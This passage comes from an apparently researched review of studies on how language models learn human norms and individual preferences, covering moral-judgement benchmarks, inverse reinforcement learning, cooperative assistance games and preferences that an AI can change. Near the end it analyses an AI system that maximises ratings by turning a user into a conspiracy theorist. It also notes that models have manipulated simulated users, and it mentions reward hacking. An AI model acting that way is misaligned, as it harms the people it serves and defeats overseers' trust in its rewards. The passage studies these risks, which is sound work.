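The models tended to make the same mistakes. People rated reading in church 6.43 on average, presumably because congregations read hymns and prayers. GPT-4.5 rated it 2.73, and Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also rated it too low, though GPT-5 rated it 1.62 too high. All four models underrated mumbling at the movies, which is probably the most considerate way to talk there. They also overrated kissing at the movies, perhaps because fiction contains so much of it.

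Strimling and colleagues suggest that cases like these may require experience as well as text. That may be right for some of them, but a simpler explanation for the church example is that the prompt was ambiguous. "Reading in church" could mean reading a hymn book or a thriller. Text contains plenty of information about hymn books, and GPT-5 erred in the opposite direction, which suggests that the models interpreted the phrase differently.

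### Why beating every participant is easier than it sounds

The researchers asked the models to predict the average, whereas the participants gave their own ratings. This matters a lot, because individual ratings scatter widely. The study reports a median standard error of 0.32 for the scenario averages, with about 40 ratings behind each one, so the ratings of a typical scenario had a standard deviation of roughly

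$$0.32 \times \sqrt{40} \approx 2.0$$

If ratings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 points, a person's rating is on average $2\sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 1.6$ points from the mean. A predictor that misses by 0.9 points is much closer. Over 50 scenarios, chance alone would rarely bring a person's average miss below 1.3. Someone who knew the exact American average for every scenario, but answered with her own ordinary opinions, would therefore miss by more than all four models.

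Strimling and colleagues reply that a rating of appropriateness is more an estimate of a shared norm than a personal preference. This is partly true, but a person who dislikes dogs might give a low rating to bringing one on a bus while knowing that most passengers wouldn't mind.

A follow-up, *Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms* (2026), removed this difficulty by asking 320 people to estimate the averages. Six models still clearly outperformed the average person. Many people gave extreme answers even when asked what others would say. So the models' advantage is real, although the original comparison exaggerated it.

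The follow-up also found that combining human and model estimates worked much better than using either alone. The reason is that different people make different mistakes, which tend to cancel out, while models share theirs. Suppose all the estimators have errors of typical size $\sigma$, and the errors of any two of them have correlation $\rho$. The average of $n$ estimates then has a typical error of

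$$\sigma\sqrt{\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}}$$

In the original study, the four models' errors had an average correlation of about 0.5. At that level, averaging any number of models would leave at least 71% of the error. If people's errors were independent, averaging 25 people would leave 20%.

This is some of the best evidence that people can still tell a model something about ordinary norms. Each person is a worse guide than the model, but a group of people has information the model lacks. However, a developer could collect this information with a survey, without needing a model that learns continually.

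The study is also limited because all four models had gone through post-training that drew on human feedback, so they had learned from more than a fixed body of text. Researchers have to test base models to find out what models learn from text alone.

### Getting moral judgements out of base models

A base model may answer badly only because it failed to treat the prompt as a question. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026) avoids this problem with Internal Coherence Maximization, a method that Jiaxin Wen and colleagues introduced in 2025. The method has a base model label a set of moral claims, such as "It's polite to quit a job with no notice," as true or false without learning from human labels.

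The procedure works like this:

1. The algorithm gives random labels to a few claims.
2. It picks another claim, shows the model the claims it has labelled so far, and proposes whichever label the model finds more likely.
3. It looks for contradictions, such as labelling both "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" as true, and tries consistent alternatives.
4. It scores the whole set of labels and keeps the change if the score rises. It sometimes keeps a change that lowers the score, so that a bad start doesn't trap it.
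5. It repeats this, revising earlier labels along the way, until it has labelled everything.

The score rewards labels that predict one another and penalises contradictions:

$$\text{score} = \alpha \sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x_i, \text{all other labelled claims}) - \text{contradictions}$$

Here $y_i$ is the label of claim $x_i$, $P$ is the probability that the base model assigns to that label, and $\alpha$ sets how much mutual prediction counts. The search starts with random labels, which are poor predictors of one another. As it replaces them, the labels come to follow a pattern that the model can easily predict, such as "true" for claims that most people would accept.

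Alizadeh and colleagues tried this on four base models with between 7 and 70 billion parameters. For every model, the labels matched the human ones at least 81% of the time on a sample from Norm Bank, a collection of about 1.7 million crowdsourced moral judgements. The smaller Llama model did little better than chance when the researchers asked it directly for its verdicts. The method also beat the post-trained chat versions of the same models.

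ETHICS, another collection of cases, groups them by type of moral reasoning. On common-sense cases, such as feeding expired meat to a neighbour's dog, the method raised the smaller Llama model's score from 65% to 86% and Mistral's from 67% to 96%. On cases about duties and fairness, the smaller Llama model's score rose from about 58% to 80%, and the largest model reached 94%.

The utilitarian results were much weaker. Mistral went from 49% to 60% and the smaller Llama model from 52% to 60%, where guessing would get 50%. The largest model reached 82%, but it had started at 76%. Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the weaker results to the difficulty of weighing consequences for several people, but their own example suggests that the problem is close calls about what people enjoy. The question is whether an afternoon of hide-and-seek with a younger brother is more pleasant if he giggles whenever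 his sibling catches him or if it tires him out enough to nap without whining. A tired parent might disagree with the official answer, and labels for such close calls follow a less consistent pattern.

### Whether coherence finds more than the majority view

The method looks for a pattern that a model can easily continue, which may not be morality. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues showed this risk in 2023 with an earlier method that also relied on consistency. When they added a fictional character's opinion to each example, the method could pick up that opinion instead of the truth. The pattern "what most people would say" is as coherent as "what is right" and much easier to find in text.

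Scores on these benchmarks don't distinguish between these patterns. Norm Bank records crowdsourced judgments, and ETHICS leaves out cases on which its annotators disagreed too much. A model that had learned only the majority view would score very well on both.

This is a weak objection when it comes to value knowledge, since knowing the majority view is a large part of value knowledge. The experiment is good evidence that pretraining supplies this knowledge and that post-training mostly makes it easier to elicit. Any benefit from later interaction has to add to what pretraining supplies. The experiment provides little evidence about moral competence, because nobody checked whether the labels depended on the right considerations.

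Another test in the same paper shows how hard scoring can be. Alizadeh and colleagues combined statements of human rights with the names of 213 groups and counted an error whenever a model failed to affirm the right. Base models failed on about 12% of the statements, chat models on about 10%, and the coherence method on 4%. All of them did better when the statement said that people *should* have the right. One statement was that people from North Korea have the right to leave their country. A model that denied this might be biased, or it might be describing North Korea's actual restrictions on leaving.

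### Noticing what nobody has pointed out

Anyone reviewing the café plan has to notice the father's savings before weighing them, and most tests of models don't test that step. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveyed 69 papers on models' moral abilities and found only one that made a model pick out the morally relevant details from raw information. The usual scenario contains almost nothing but those details, as if the woman had sent only the line about her father and not the rest of the spreadsheet. Only three of the papers tested whether a model could tell that it needed to know more.

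*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 dilemmas from published collections to six models and to members of the public. Another 590 people then compared pairs of answers on questions such as which one better identified the morally important features. No model did significantly worse than the public on any of these questions, and four of the six did better at identifying the important features.

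In a second experiment, the researchers took personal stories from an unpublished collection, removed morally loaded wording and left the important facts among irrelevant ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 now did significantly worse than people at identifying the important facts, while the other three models did about as well. Once the models had listed the facts, all six were roughly as good as people at explaining why those facts mattered and reaching a conclusion.

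The reversal is fairly small. The researchers analysed the comparisons with the same formula that converts reward-model scores into probabilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.35 below the human answers, so a rater would prefer its answer about 41% of the time. The corresponding figure for the best model in the first experiment was about 58%.

The human answers were also better than average, because the researchers chose the best one for each case. And raters didn't prefer the answers of professional moral philosophers to those of the public. Either philosophers have no special skill at this, or the raters couldn't recognise it and might also have missed differences between people and models.

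The six models date from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones may well do better, though general progress doesn't guarantee it. *MoReBench* (Chiu et al., 2026) found that scores on mathematics, coding and science tests don't predict how well models reason about moral problems.

If someone told the model what it had missed, continual learning could help it notice such things. The woman is unlikely to do so. She would probably have mentioned the savings herself if she had thought they were a problem, and if she didn't think so, she wouldn't know the reply had left anything out.

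### Giving the same answer twice

A competent judge also has to ignore irrelevant details. Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and colleagues make this central to *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*, published in *Nature* in February 2026. They worry that a model's correct answer may only echo something similar in its training text, so they want testers to write unfamiliar cases and then vary the details. For example, lying to a spouse is usually wrong but fine when planning a surprise party, while the day of the week makes no difference.

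Current models sometimes fail a simpler version of this test. UAB Reporter (2026), the news site of a university where one of the co-authors teaches, quotes the paper's report that models gave "directly opposite answers to identical questions" when they had to write a brief reply instead of choosing from a list. The format of a question is morally irrelevant. If the woman would get different advice by asking "yes or no?", it is hard to say which answer reflects what the model has learned.

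Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, tested for transitivity, a minimal kind of consistency. Anyone who thinks cruelty is worse than disloyalty, and disloyalty is worse than sacrilege, should also think cruelty is worse than sacrilege. Otherwise, no ranking of the three could explain their choices.

The researchers gave five models pairs of one-sentence descriptions of wrongs and asked which was worse. Each wrong violated one of seven principles based on moral foundations theory, a psychological account that sorts moral concerns into kinds such as care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Each model judged all 21 pairings of the principles at six levels of severity and in two orders of presentation, which produced 60 sets of choices. The researchers recorded the probability that the model gave to each answer instead of asking repeatedly.

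In 36 of the 60 sets, the options that the model favoured fitted a single ranking. Random choices would do so only about once in 416 attempts, because just 5,040 of the roughly 2.1 million possible patterns of choice fit any ranking. The choices clearly had structure, but it wasn't stable. Reversing the order of presentation changed the ranking, or whether there was one, in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one set, Grok went from ranking physical harm as the worst of the seven wrongs to ranking it sixth. Only eight sets passed a stricter test, which required the model to favour the higher-ranked wrong with at least 90% probability every time, and six of those came from GPT-5.2.

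Averaging each model's twelve sets hid all this. Four of the five models then had clean and nearly identical rankings, with physical harm at the top and disloyalty at the bottom. Suppose a model gives a 95% probability to harm being worse than disloyalty when harm comes first, but only 35% when it comes second. The average is 65%, a mild preference that the model didn't show in either order. Wasson and colleagues call the averaged ranking an artefact.

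That seems a little harsh, because experimenters average over orders to remove this kind of bias, and what remains may reflect something the model learned. But a person who asks for advice gets only one order, so the average is a poor guide to how the model will treat her, even if it is a good guide to what the model knows about values.

All five models ran with reasoning switched off, and the measurement used the first piece of text that each would have produced. Models that reason before answering might be more consistent. People's moral judgements also shift with the order of the options, but the study didn't compare the size of the effect in models and in people.

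### Predicting a judgement and sharing it

Strimling and colleagues tested models on what Americans think, whereas Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, collected 21 models' own ratings of how wrong 116 acts were, from 0 (not at all) to 4 (extremely). The study compared these with ratings from a nationally representative survey of Americans. The models gave harsher ratings than the public to violations of care, fairness and liberty, such as a boy chuckling at an amputee on the subway. They gave more lenient ratings to violations of authority, sanctity and especially loyalty, such as an employee joking with competitors about his company's bad year. For almost every developer, the larger and more capable models' ratings were further from the public's.

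This is consistent with the finding that models predict norms well. A model can predict what the average American would say and still give a different rating, as a person can. So a failure to learn the norms probably doesn't explain the difference, at least in the newer models.

It could still matter in practice. If the woman's father believes that parents should back their children whatever the risk, he may see his savings as his to give, and a model that treats loyalty as minor could misread him. Talking with the father would help, but more data about the average American wouldn't.

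Kirgis couldn't tell where the differences come from. Models from the same developer resembled one another, so post-training may be the source, but the study included no base models to check this against. The survey is about a decade old, so some of the gap may reflect changes in public opinion since then.

### Moral concepts inside the models

Researchers can also look inside a network for signs of what it has learned. In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026), Reblitz-Richardson trained probes on three small base models. A probe is a simple classifier that works on the numbers a network computes while processing a sentence. Each probe learned to tell sentences about one of six moral foundations, such as care/harm or fairness, from neutral sentences. Each probe picks out a direction in the space of those numbers.

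The six directions had an average similarity of about 0.26. It would be 1 if the models had only a general sense that a sentence was about morality, and near 0 if the six concepts had nothing in common. A matching set of non-moral concepts averaged 0.013. So the models distinguish kinds of moral concern while also representing something those kinds have in common. This arrangement appeared early in pretraining.

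The study found no sign that the models group the foundations as psychologists do, with care, fairness and liberty in one group and loyalty, authority and sanctity in the other. But the test was too weak for this result to be evidence against the grouping. There are only ten ways to divide six foundations into two groups of three, so even a perfect match would occur by chance 10% of the time.

Probes can also find information that a model never uses. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026), by Yu, Yi and colleagues, gives stronger evidence that models use the information because it includes interventions. The researchers found a direction for each of five moral foundations in 14 models, then shifted the models' internal numbers along it. In 68 of 70 cases, the models' answers to a moral questionnaire changed steadily in the expected way, so the directions do influence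 what models say about morality.

Seven of the 14 were base models, and the other seven were their post-trained versions. All the base models already separated the five foundations from mere breaches of convention, although sometimes only slightly. Post-training strengthened some of these distinctions and weakened others, but it didn't create them. These findings fit the results from the coherence method and suggest that feedback from users after release would mostly change how much weight a model gives to concerns it can already represent.

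### Words for what bodies feel

Text may convey some parts of a concept better than others. In a 2025 paper in *Nature Human Behaviour*, Qihui Xu and colleagues compared people's ratings of about 4,400 words with ratings from language models, including versions of GPT and Gemini. The ratings covered emotion, concreteness, the senses, and how strongly people associate a word with movements of the hands, mouth or other parts of the body. The models matched people well on the ratings that had little to do with the body, less well on the senses, and worst on movement. Models that had also trained on images did better on ratings related to vision.

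Words such as "pain" and "comfort" have both kinds of content. Many texts describe pain as bad, as something people try to avoid, and as a reason for sympathy, and the results suggest that models learn this. How a particular pain feels and how it changes when a person shifts their weight are closer to the content that the models captured poorly.

Most moral questions depend mainly on the first kind of content. People can judge that breaking someone's wrist is wrong without knowing exactly how a broken wrist feels. The second kind matters more in work such as nursing, where a carer has to judge whether a position has become unbearable for a patient who can't say so. The improvement from images suggests that other kinds of data could fill some of these gaps during training, but not that learning has to continue after release.

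### Whether value knowledge was ever the problem

In October 2023, the researcher Matthew Barnett argued on the forum LessWrong that models' good moral judgement should change how people think about the risks of AI. For years, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had stressed how hard it would be to specify what people value. In a story by MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, a man asks a wish-granting device to get his mother out of a burning building and far away from it. His wish doesn't rule out an explosion, so the device blows up the building, which throws her body clear.

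Barnett pointed out that GPT-4 would easily identify what was wrong with this outcome, and that it judged ordinary moral questions about as well as most people do. He argued that if developers can ask a model how good an outcome is, they have a usable specification of human values before anyone has built a dangerously capable system. He thought this made one part of the problem much easier than MIRI had suggested, but he didn't claim that it solved the whole problem.

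Yudkowsky and his colleague Rob Bensinger replied that they had always expected a sufficiently capable AI to understand what people want, and that the hard part was making it care. Bensinger had written a post in 2013 titled "The Genie Knows, But Doesn't Care". Barnett agreed that they had never predicted AI would lack this understanding, but he argued that people can now use it, for instance by having one model score another's behaviour during training.

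Snoswell and colleagues make a similar proposal. They describe the gap between models' moral understanding and their behaviour as an opportunity. They argue that judging an answer is easier than producing one, so a model that judges well can help train one that behaves well. Alizadeh and colleagues tried a small version of this, using a base model's labels to build a reward model. The reward model agreed with human moral judgements between 71% and 75% of the time. An assistant trained on its scores won about 72% of comparisons with one trained on a reward model built from human labels.

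That supports Barnett's view that the knowledge is usable, but a reward model that is wrong about a quarter of the time leaves a lot of room for reward hacking. The tests of moral competence also give some reason to doubt that a model's judgements stay reliable when another model is training to score well on them, because a model acting as judge can overlook the same things as a human rater.

The tests in this section don't settle Yudkowsky and Bensinger's worry, because they measure answers to questions, and a model can answer well without acting on its answer. The dispute also affects what to expect from further learning. More contact with people should help if models mainly lack information about them. If models mostly have that information and don't act on it, the effect of more contact will depend on what the training rewards.

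## Formal results on what interaction can reveal about a person's values

The tests in the previous section mostly concern what people in general approve of. An assistant also has to work out what one person wants, and that person's behaviour is often the best evidence. Mathematical work on this problem shows that interaction can reveal things that watching can't. But interaction helps only a learner that starts with roughly correct assumptions about how people act, and it can't determine which preferences the system should serve when the system itself changes them.

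### Inferring goals from behaviour

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, which scores outcomes, and the system learns behaviour that earns a high score. In inverse reinforcement learning, the system instead observes behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell formulated the problem in 2000. One of their reasons for caring about it, quoted in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), is that a reward function often describes behaviour much more compactly than a list of actions does. A reward function also carries over to new situations. If you know that a driver wants to get home quickly and safely, you can predict roughly what she will do at a junction where you have never seen her drive.

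The inference needs an assumption about how goals lead to actions. Early methods assumed that people act optimally. A common later assumption, Boltzmann rationality, is that people choose better options more often but not always:

$$P(a) = \frac{e^{\beta R(a)}}{\sum_b e^{\beta R(b)}}$$

Here $R(a)$ is how much the person values option $a$, and $\beta$ is how reliably they choose what they value. Standard RLHF makes the same assumption, because it uses this formula with two options and $\beta = 1$ to predict a rater's choices from reward-model scores.

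Under this assumption, occasional mistakes are useful evidence. If someone always picks thrillers, we learn that she likes them best, but not by how much. If she picks thrillers three times as often as comedies, the formula gives a difference in value of $\ln 3 / \beta$.

In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) studied people who are still finding out what they like. If an observer knows only that a person's average loss from bad choices shrinks towards zero, the observer can do well at identifying the best option by assuming that the person's latest choice is their favourite. However, no method can guarantee to recover how strong the person's preferences are. If the person follows the Boltzmann formula and their estimates of what they like converge on the truth, counting their choices recovers the relative strengths of their preferences.

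These results depend on people's mistakes fading or following a known formula, but some mistakes do neither. Suppose a person drinks tea every day. They may like tea, or they may prefer coffee and wrongly believe there is none in the house. Tea is equally likely under both hypotheses, so an observer who starts at 50:50 will still be at 50:50 after a year.

### Why behaviour can't separate goals from mistakes

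*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that the problem is much more general. The paper describes a person by a pair $(p, R)$, where $R$ is the reward function and $p$ is a planner, which turns goals into behaviour and contains all the person's biases and limitations. The observer sees only the resulting policy $\pi = p(R)$, which is what the person does in each situation.

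For any behaviour and any reward function whatsoever, some planner connects the two. Suppose the woman with the café plan goes ahead and loses her father's savings. Besides the sensible explanation, that she wanted a thriving café and was too optimistic, her behaviour fits several absurd ones:

- She has no goals at all, and her planner produces this behaviour regardless.
- She is perfectly rational, and her only goal is to do exactly what she did, so she meant every apparent mistake.
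- She is perfectly anti-rational, and she wanted the opposite of what she did.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring simple explanations, as scientists usually do when there are too many, doesn't help here. A full description of $p$ and $R$ is enough to calculate the behaviour $\pi$ by applying $p$ to $R$, so no pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. The absurd pairs add only a line or two to a description of the behaviour, so they are about as simple as any explanation can be. The sensible pair is probably more complex, because it has to specify many biases in detail, such as how far an irrelevant number sways what people will pay for chocolate as opposed to wine.

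That last step is a conjecture, since nobody has a formal definition of "sensible". Another part of the result doesn't depend on it. If $(p, R)$ fits the behaviour, so does $(-p, -R)$, in which the person wants the reverse of everything and also plans in reverse. The two pairs are almost equally simple, so a preference for simplicity can't distinguish a person's goals from their opposites.

Asking the person doesn't solve this problem. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, including how they would answer any question. A sincere "I regret it" counts as evidence of regret only if the observer assumes that people's reports usually reflect what they want.

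Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative and argue that people must share many of them, because people often agree about who is being irrational. Text can therefore help, since a model trained on novels and advice columns can pick up the assumptions people use to interpret one another's behaviour. It would also pick up people's disagreements about how to interpret behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour.

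So the theorem rules out learning values from behaviour alone, but it is compatible with learning a great deal from behaviour under some reasonable assumptions. The other work in this section relies on different assumptions of this kind.

### Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, pointed out two flaws in the idea of a robot that watches a person and adopts their reward function. First, a robot that watches someone get coffee every morning might try to get coffee for itself. Giving it the goal of satisfying the person's preferences easily fixes this. Second, watching someone make coffee efficiently is a poor way to learn how to make it. A good teacher slows down, explains the steps and shows where the spare filters are, but standard inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the person acts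 as though nobody were watching.

Their alternative is a game between a human and a robot. Both see the state of the world, $s$, and each other's actions, $a^H$ and $a^R$. Only the human knows $\theta$, a set of numbers that describes what the human wants, but both know how likely each value of $\theta$ was at the start. On each turn both receive the same reward, $R(s, a^{H}, a^{R}; \theta)$, and both try to maximise the total, with later rewards usually counting for less. The robot can't see the reward it is trying to maximise, so learning about $\theta$ helps it earn more.

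In their example, a paperclip is worth 0.49 to the human and a staple 0.51. The human makes two items while the robot watches. The robot then works alone and can make 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each.

| What the human makes | Value of those items | What the robot then makes | Value of the robot's items | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.90 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.00 | 51.00 |

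Making two staples is the best choice for someone working alone, but it misleads the robot into thinking that staples matter much more than paperclips. Making one of each instead loses the human 0.02 at the start but gains about 4 overall. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that the human should make one of each whenever a paperclip's value lies between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55. The human player teaches the robot because teaching maximises their shared reward, without being programmed to teach.

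Asking questions helps for the same reason. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a rule for assistants built on language models. The assistant lists several things the user might mean and estimates how good its response would be with and without an answer to its question. It asks only if the expected improvement outweighs the bother to the user. In a test of planning household tasks, with other language models playing the users, the assistant satisfied 56–59% of users' preferences, against 44% for a model specially trained to ask questions, and asked about a fifth as many questions. The assistant needed no extra training, so the gain came from using a fixed model differently.

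For the café plan, "Does your father know?" is a valuable question because the two answers call for different advice. But the rule compares only possibilities that the language model has already listed. If the list doesn't include the possibility that the father doesn't know, the rule assigns no value to asking.

The game also assumes that the human knows exactly what she wants and that $\theta$ never changes. The best strategies assume that the players have coordinated perfectly in advance, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call "clearly infeasible" in reality. The father isn't a player, so his interests count only as far as his daughter's reward function includes them.

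### Scaling the idea up with AssistanceZero

For years researchers could solve these games only in very simple settings, usually with about ten goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built one with more than $10^{400}$ possible goals, using a simplified version of the video game Minecraft. Only the human player sees the blueprint of a house, but both the human and the assistant can place or break blocks in an 11 by 10 by 10 grid. The pair gains a point for each correct change and loses one for each incorrect change.

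A standard reinforcement learning algorithm learned to do almost nothing, because an assistant that doesn't know the goal places most blocks wrongly and loses points. AssistanceZero uses a network to predict the finished house and the human's next moves from everything both players have done so far, and a separate search procedure to choose actions based on those predictions.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested several assistants with a simulated human player, on houses that the assistants hadn't seen in training.

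| Assistant | Share of the house it built | Building actions left to the simulated human |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 245 |
| Predicts the human's actions and copies them when confident | 2.3% | 240 |
| The same, with further training to imitate an expert assistant | 2.9% | 241 |
| AssistanceZero | 26.0% | 179 |

Sixteen people then each built a house with different helpers and rated each helper's helpfulness out of five. AssistanceZero averaged 3.1, the assistant that imitated an expert averaged 1.7, and an experienced human player averaged 4.0. Participants liked how AssistanceZero learned from corrections. For example, if it built the walls too high and the player broke one of the extra blocks, it would break the others.

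The comparison slightly favors AssistanceZero. The imitating assistant learned from only nine recorded sessions with an expert, and Laidlaw and colleagues didn't test full RLHF because it doesn't fit the game easily. Still, the study shows that an assistant can learn a complicated goal through interaction without live updating. In the test with people, the assistant had already finished training and adapted to each player using the history of the current game.

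Its success also depended on a good model of how people play. Laidlaw and colleagues trained assistants with eight different simulated humans. Assistants trained with near-optimal players did worst across the range of partners, and those trained with players that combined planning with imitation of real people did best. Minecraft players can also see the correct answer, whereas the woman with the café plan has no blueprint of the life she wants.

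For chatbots, Laidlaw and colleagues propose a similar game, in which one language model plays a user with a hidden task and another, which is given the task, judges the result. The assistant would then earn no reward for fooling the simulated user. This could work well for code, where the judge can run hidden tests. For advice about a father's pension, someone would first have to specify what counts as a good outcome.

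### When more interaction makes a learner surer of a mistake

The tea drinker shows what happens when the model of the person is wrong. Suppose an assistant stops watching and offers coffee. Someone who prefers tea accepts with probability 0.1, and someone who prefers coffee accepts with probability 0.9. Starting from 50:50, one acceptance gives

$$P(\text{prefers coffee} \mid \text{accepts}) = \frac{0.9}{0.9 + 0.1} = 0.90$$

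A single offer has achieved what a year of watching couldn't. But suppose tea lovers often accept out of politeness, so that their real probability is 0.6. The correct belief after one acceptance is then $0.9/(0.9+0.6) = 0.60$. After two independent acceptances it is

$$\frac{0.9^2}{0.9^2 + 0.6^2} \approx 0.69$$

A learner that ignores politeness instead calculates $0.9^2/(0.9^2 + 0.1^2) \approx 0.99$ from the same two acceptances, so it assigns near certainty to something that is only moderately likely.

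More offers don't correct this. If a polite tea lover accepts 12 offers out of 20, the learner that ignores politeness ends up more than 99.9% sure that the person prefers coffee. The learner with the right probabilities is 99.8% sure that the person prefers tea, because it gives proper weight to the eight refusals, which a coffee lover would rarely make.

The mistaken learner would have done much better if it had allowed for error in its assumptions. With even a 1% chance assigned to tea lovers accepting 60% of the time, the same 20 offers would have left it about 83% sure that the person prefers tea. But it still couldn't distinguish the polite tea lover from a coffee lover who refuses 40% of offers to avoid being a nuisance. The two behave identically however many offers are made, which is a small-scale version of Armstrong and Mindermann's problem.

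The assistant might learn more by leaving both drinks on the table and going away, so that neither choice would please or trouble anyone. This also assumes something, that people choose what they like when nobody is there, but that is easier to believe than the assumption that nobody is ever polite. The same applies to the woman's thumbs-up if she clicks it partly to be nice.

### Identifying a biased user by intervening

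Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, ask when a system can tell whether a user's choices come from a cognitive bias. In their model, a user repeatedly chooses among options with unknown success rates, as an office worker might choose among lunch places. The user follows a rule called Thompson sampling, which draws a success rate for each option at random from the user's current beliefs, then picks the option with the highest rate drawn. The observer sees the user's choices but not whether those choices succeed.

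One kind of biased user misperceives outcomes at fixed rates. They register a success as a success with probability $u$ and mistake a failure for a success with probability $v$. An option that succeeds at rate $\mu$ therefore seems to succeed at rate

$$\nu = u\mu + v(1-\mu)$$

If $u = 0.75$ and $v = 0.15$, a lunch place that is good 60% of the time seems good to the biased user 51% of the time. An unbiased user with the same starting beliefs, in a town where that place really is good 51% of the time, would make choices with exactly the same probabilities. No method that uses only the choices can tell these two users apart better than chance, however many it has.

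Another kind of user has confirmation bias. They register every success, but the surer they are that an option is good, the more likely they are to see its failures as successes. Biechy and colleagues prove that such a user can get stuck on a bad option forever, and that an observer can detect the bias by making the user's chosen option fail many times in a row. A biased user stays with the option after failures that would make an unbiased user give up on it.

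The proof depends on these assumptions:

1. The user is either unbiased or has confirmation bias of this particular form, and both types choose by Thompson sampling.
2. The observer can calculate what the user believes when the test begins, and those beliefs are the same for both types.
3. The user is already confident enough in the option that a biased user would probably explain away every failure.
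4. The observer can make the option fail and can keep the user choosing it during the test. A variant of the test doesn't force the choices and makes the option fail only when the user picks it.

Under these conditions, for any error rate $\delta$ above zero, a long enough run of failures lets the observer identify the type from the user's next free choice with error at most $\delta$. In simulations with a target error rate of 10%, the test needed 16 rounds with forced choices and 27 without, although the formal guarantee required 260.

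Biechy and colleagues conclude that robust alignment requires active intervention, but their theorems are narrower. They prove that observation alone fails for some biases and that intervention works for others.

| | Misperception at fixed rates | Confirmation bias |
|---|---|---|
| Watching choices | Can't identify the bias | Unknown |
| Making options fail | Can't identify it if $v = 0$; not worked out if $v > 0$ | Can identify the bias, given the assumptions above |

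So they have not proved, for either bias, both that watching fails to provide the missing information and that making options fail provides it. In their simulations of fixed-rate misperception, an observer who could also see the outcomes learned which users were biased without intervening, so intervention is not the only way to get this information.

The test wouldn't suit real users either. Biechy and colleagues say that 16 forced failures would be far too disruptive and that developers should never fabricate outcomes. The assumption about beliefs also matters, because the observer has to know whether a café owner who carries on after six bad months is ignoring the evidence or has ten good years behind her. Even a correct result shows only that she has a bias, not what she would want without it.

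### Preferences that the system itself can change

All these models treat what the person wants as fixed. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, drop that assumption. In their model, $\theta$ stands for the person's cognitive state, which includes preferences, beliefs, moods and anything else that affects how they judge events. At each step the system takes an action $a_t$, and the world and the person may both change:

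$$(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1}) \sim T(\cdot \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$$

Each cognitive state has its own reward function $R_\theta$, so a person can judge the same event good today and bad next year. Carroll and colleagues call a situation normatively ambiguous if no way of behaving is best under the reward function of every cognitive state the person could reach.

Their main example is Bob, whose AI system can show him conspiracy theories. As he is now, Bob rates this at −100. If the system does it anyway, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and rates each further step at +100. A system that adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them would collect a total over $H$ steps of

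$$-100 + 100(H-1) = 100(H-2)$$

Leaving Bob alone yields no reward, so over three or more steps the best policy is to turn him into a conspiracy theorist. The system is right about what Bob wants at every point, including after he comes to want the theories.

Optimizing only for Bob's original preferences fixes this case but fails in others. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when he starts using the system, it will try to keep him one. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek dreams of being a poet but would hate the life once he had it. A system that optimized for his original ambition would push him to become a poet and remain one. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find a problem with each.

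| Whose judgement counts | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | The system gains by making people easier to satisfy |
| The person at the end | Any influence is fine if the person ends up approving |
| The person at the start | The system resists later changes of mind, or pushes Derek into poetry |
| The person as they would have become without the system | The system can't help anyone improve on that, and may still push Derek into poetry |
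| The person at each moment, but the system mustn't affect how they change | Often the only permitted action is to do nothing |
| The person now, with no thought for later steps | The system may serve clickbait, which pleases now and disappoints later |
| One version that the designers consider correct | The designers have to choose it, and pursuing its goals can still change the person |
| Every version that the person could become | The system may act only if all of them prefer that to its absence, which often rules out everything |

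"Learn what the person wants" can mean more than one objective. These objectives conflict even when, as Carroll and colleagues assume, the system already knows every reward function and exactly how its actions would change the person. Learning more through interaction therefore can't resolve the conflict.

The mathematics can't show which changes are acceptable either. If the system played Bob opera that he found tedious at first and later loved, the numbers could be the same, and many people would approve. In the café example, months of encouragement might turn the woman's passing idea into her greatest ambition, and she might then be grateful to the assistant. Whether it helped her or talked her into something depends on how the change came about, which a final rating doesn't record. Models have in fact learned to manipulate simulated users in experiments described in the next section.

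Later papers try to limit such influence or sort good changes from bad. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes a cap on how far and how fast a system may shift someone's preferences. This would protect Bob from a sudden conversion, but it would also restrain a good teacher. Someone also has to set the cap. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) considers whole populations rather than individuals, where a system that aims at today's norms may fall behind as they change.

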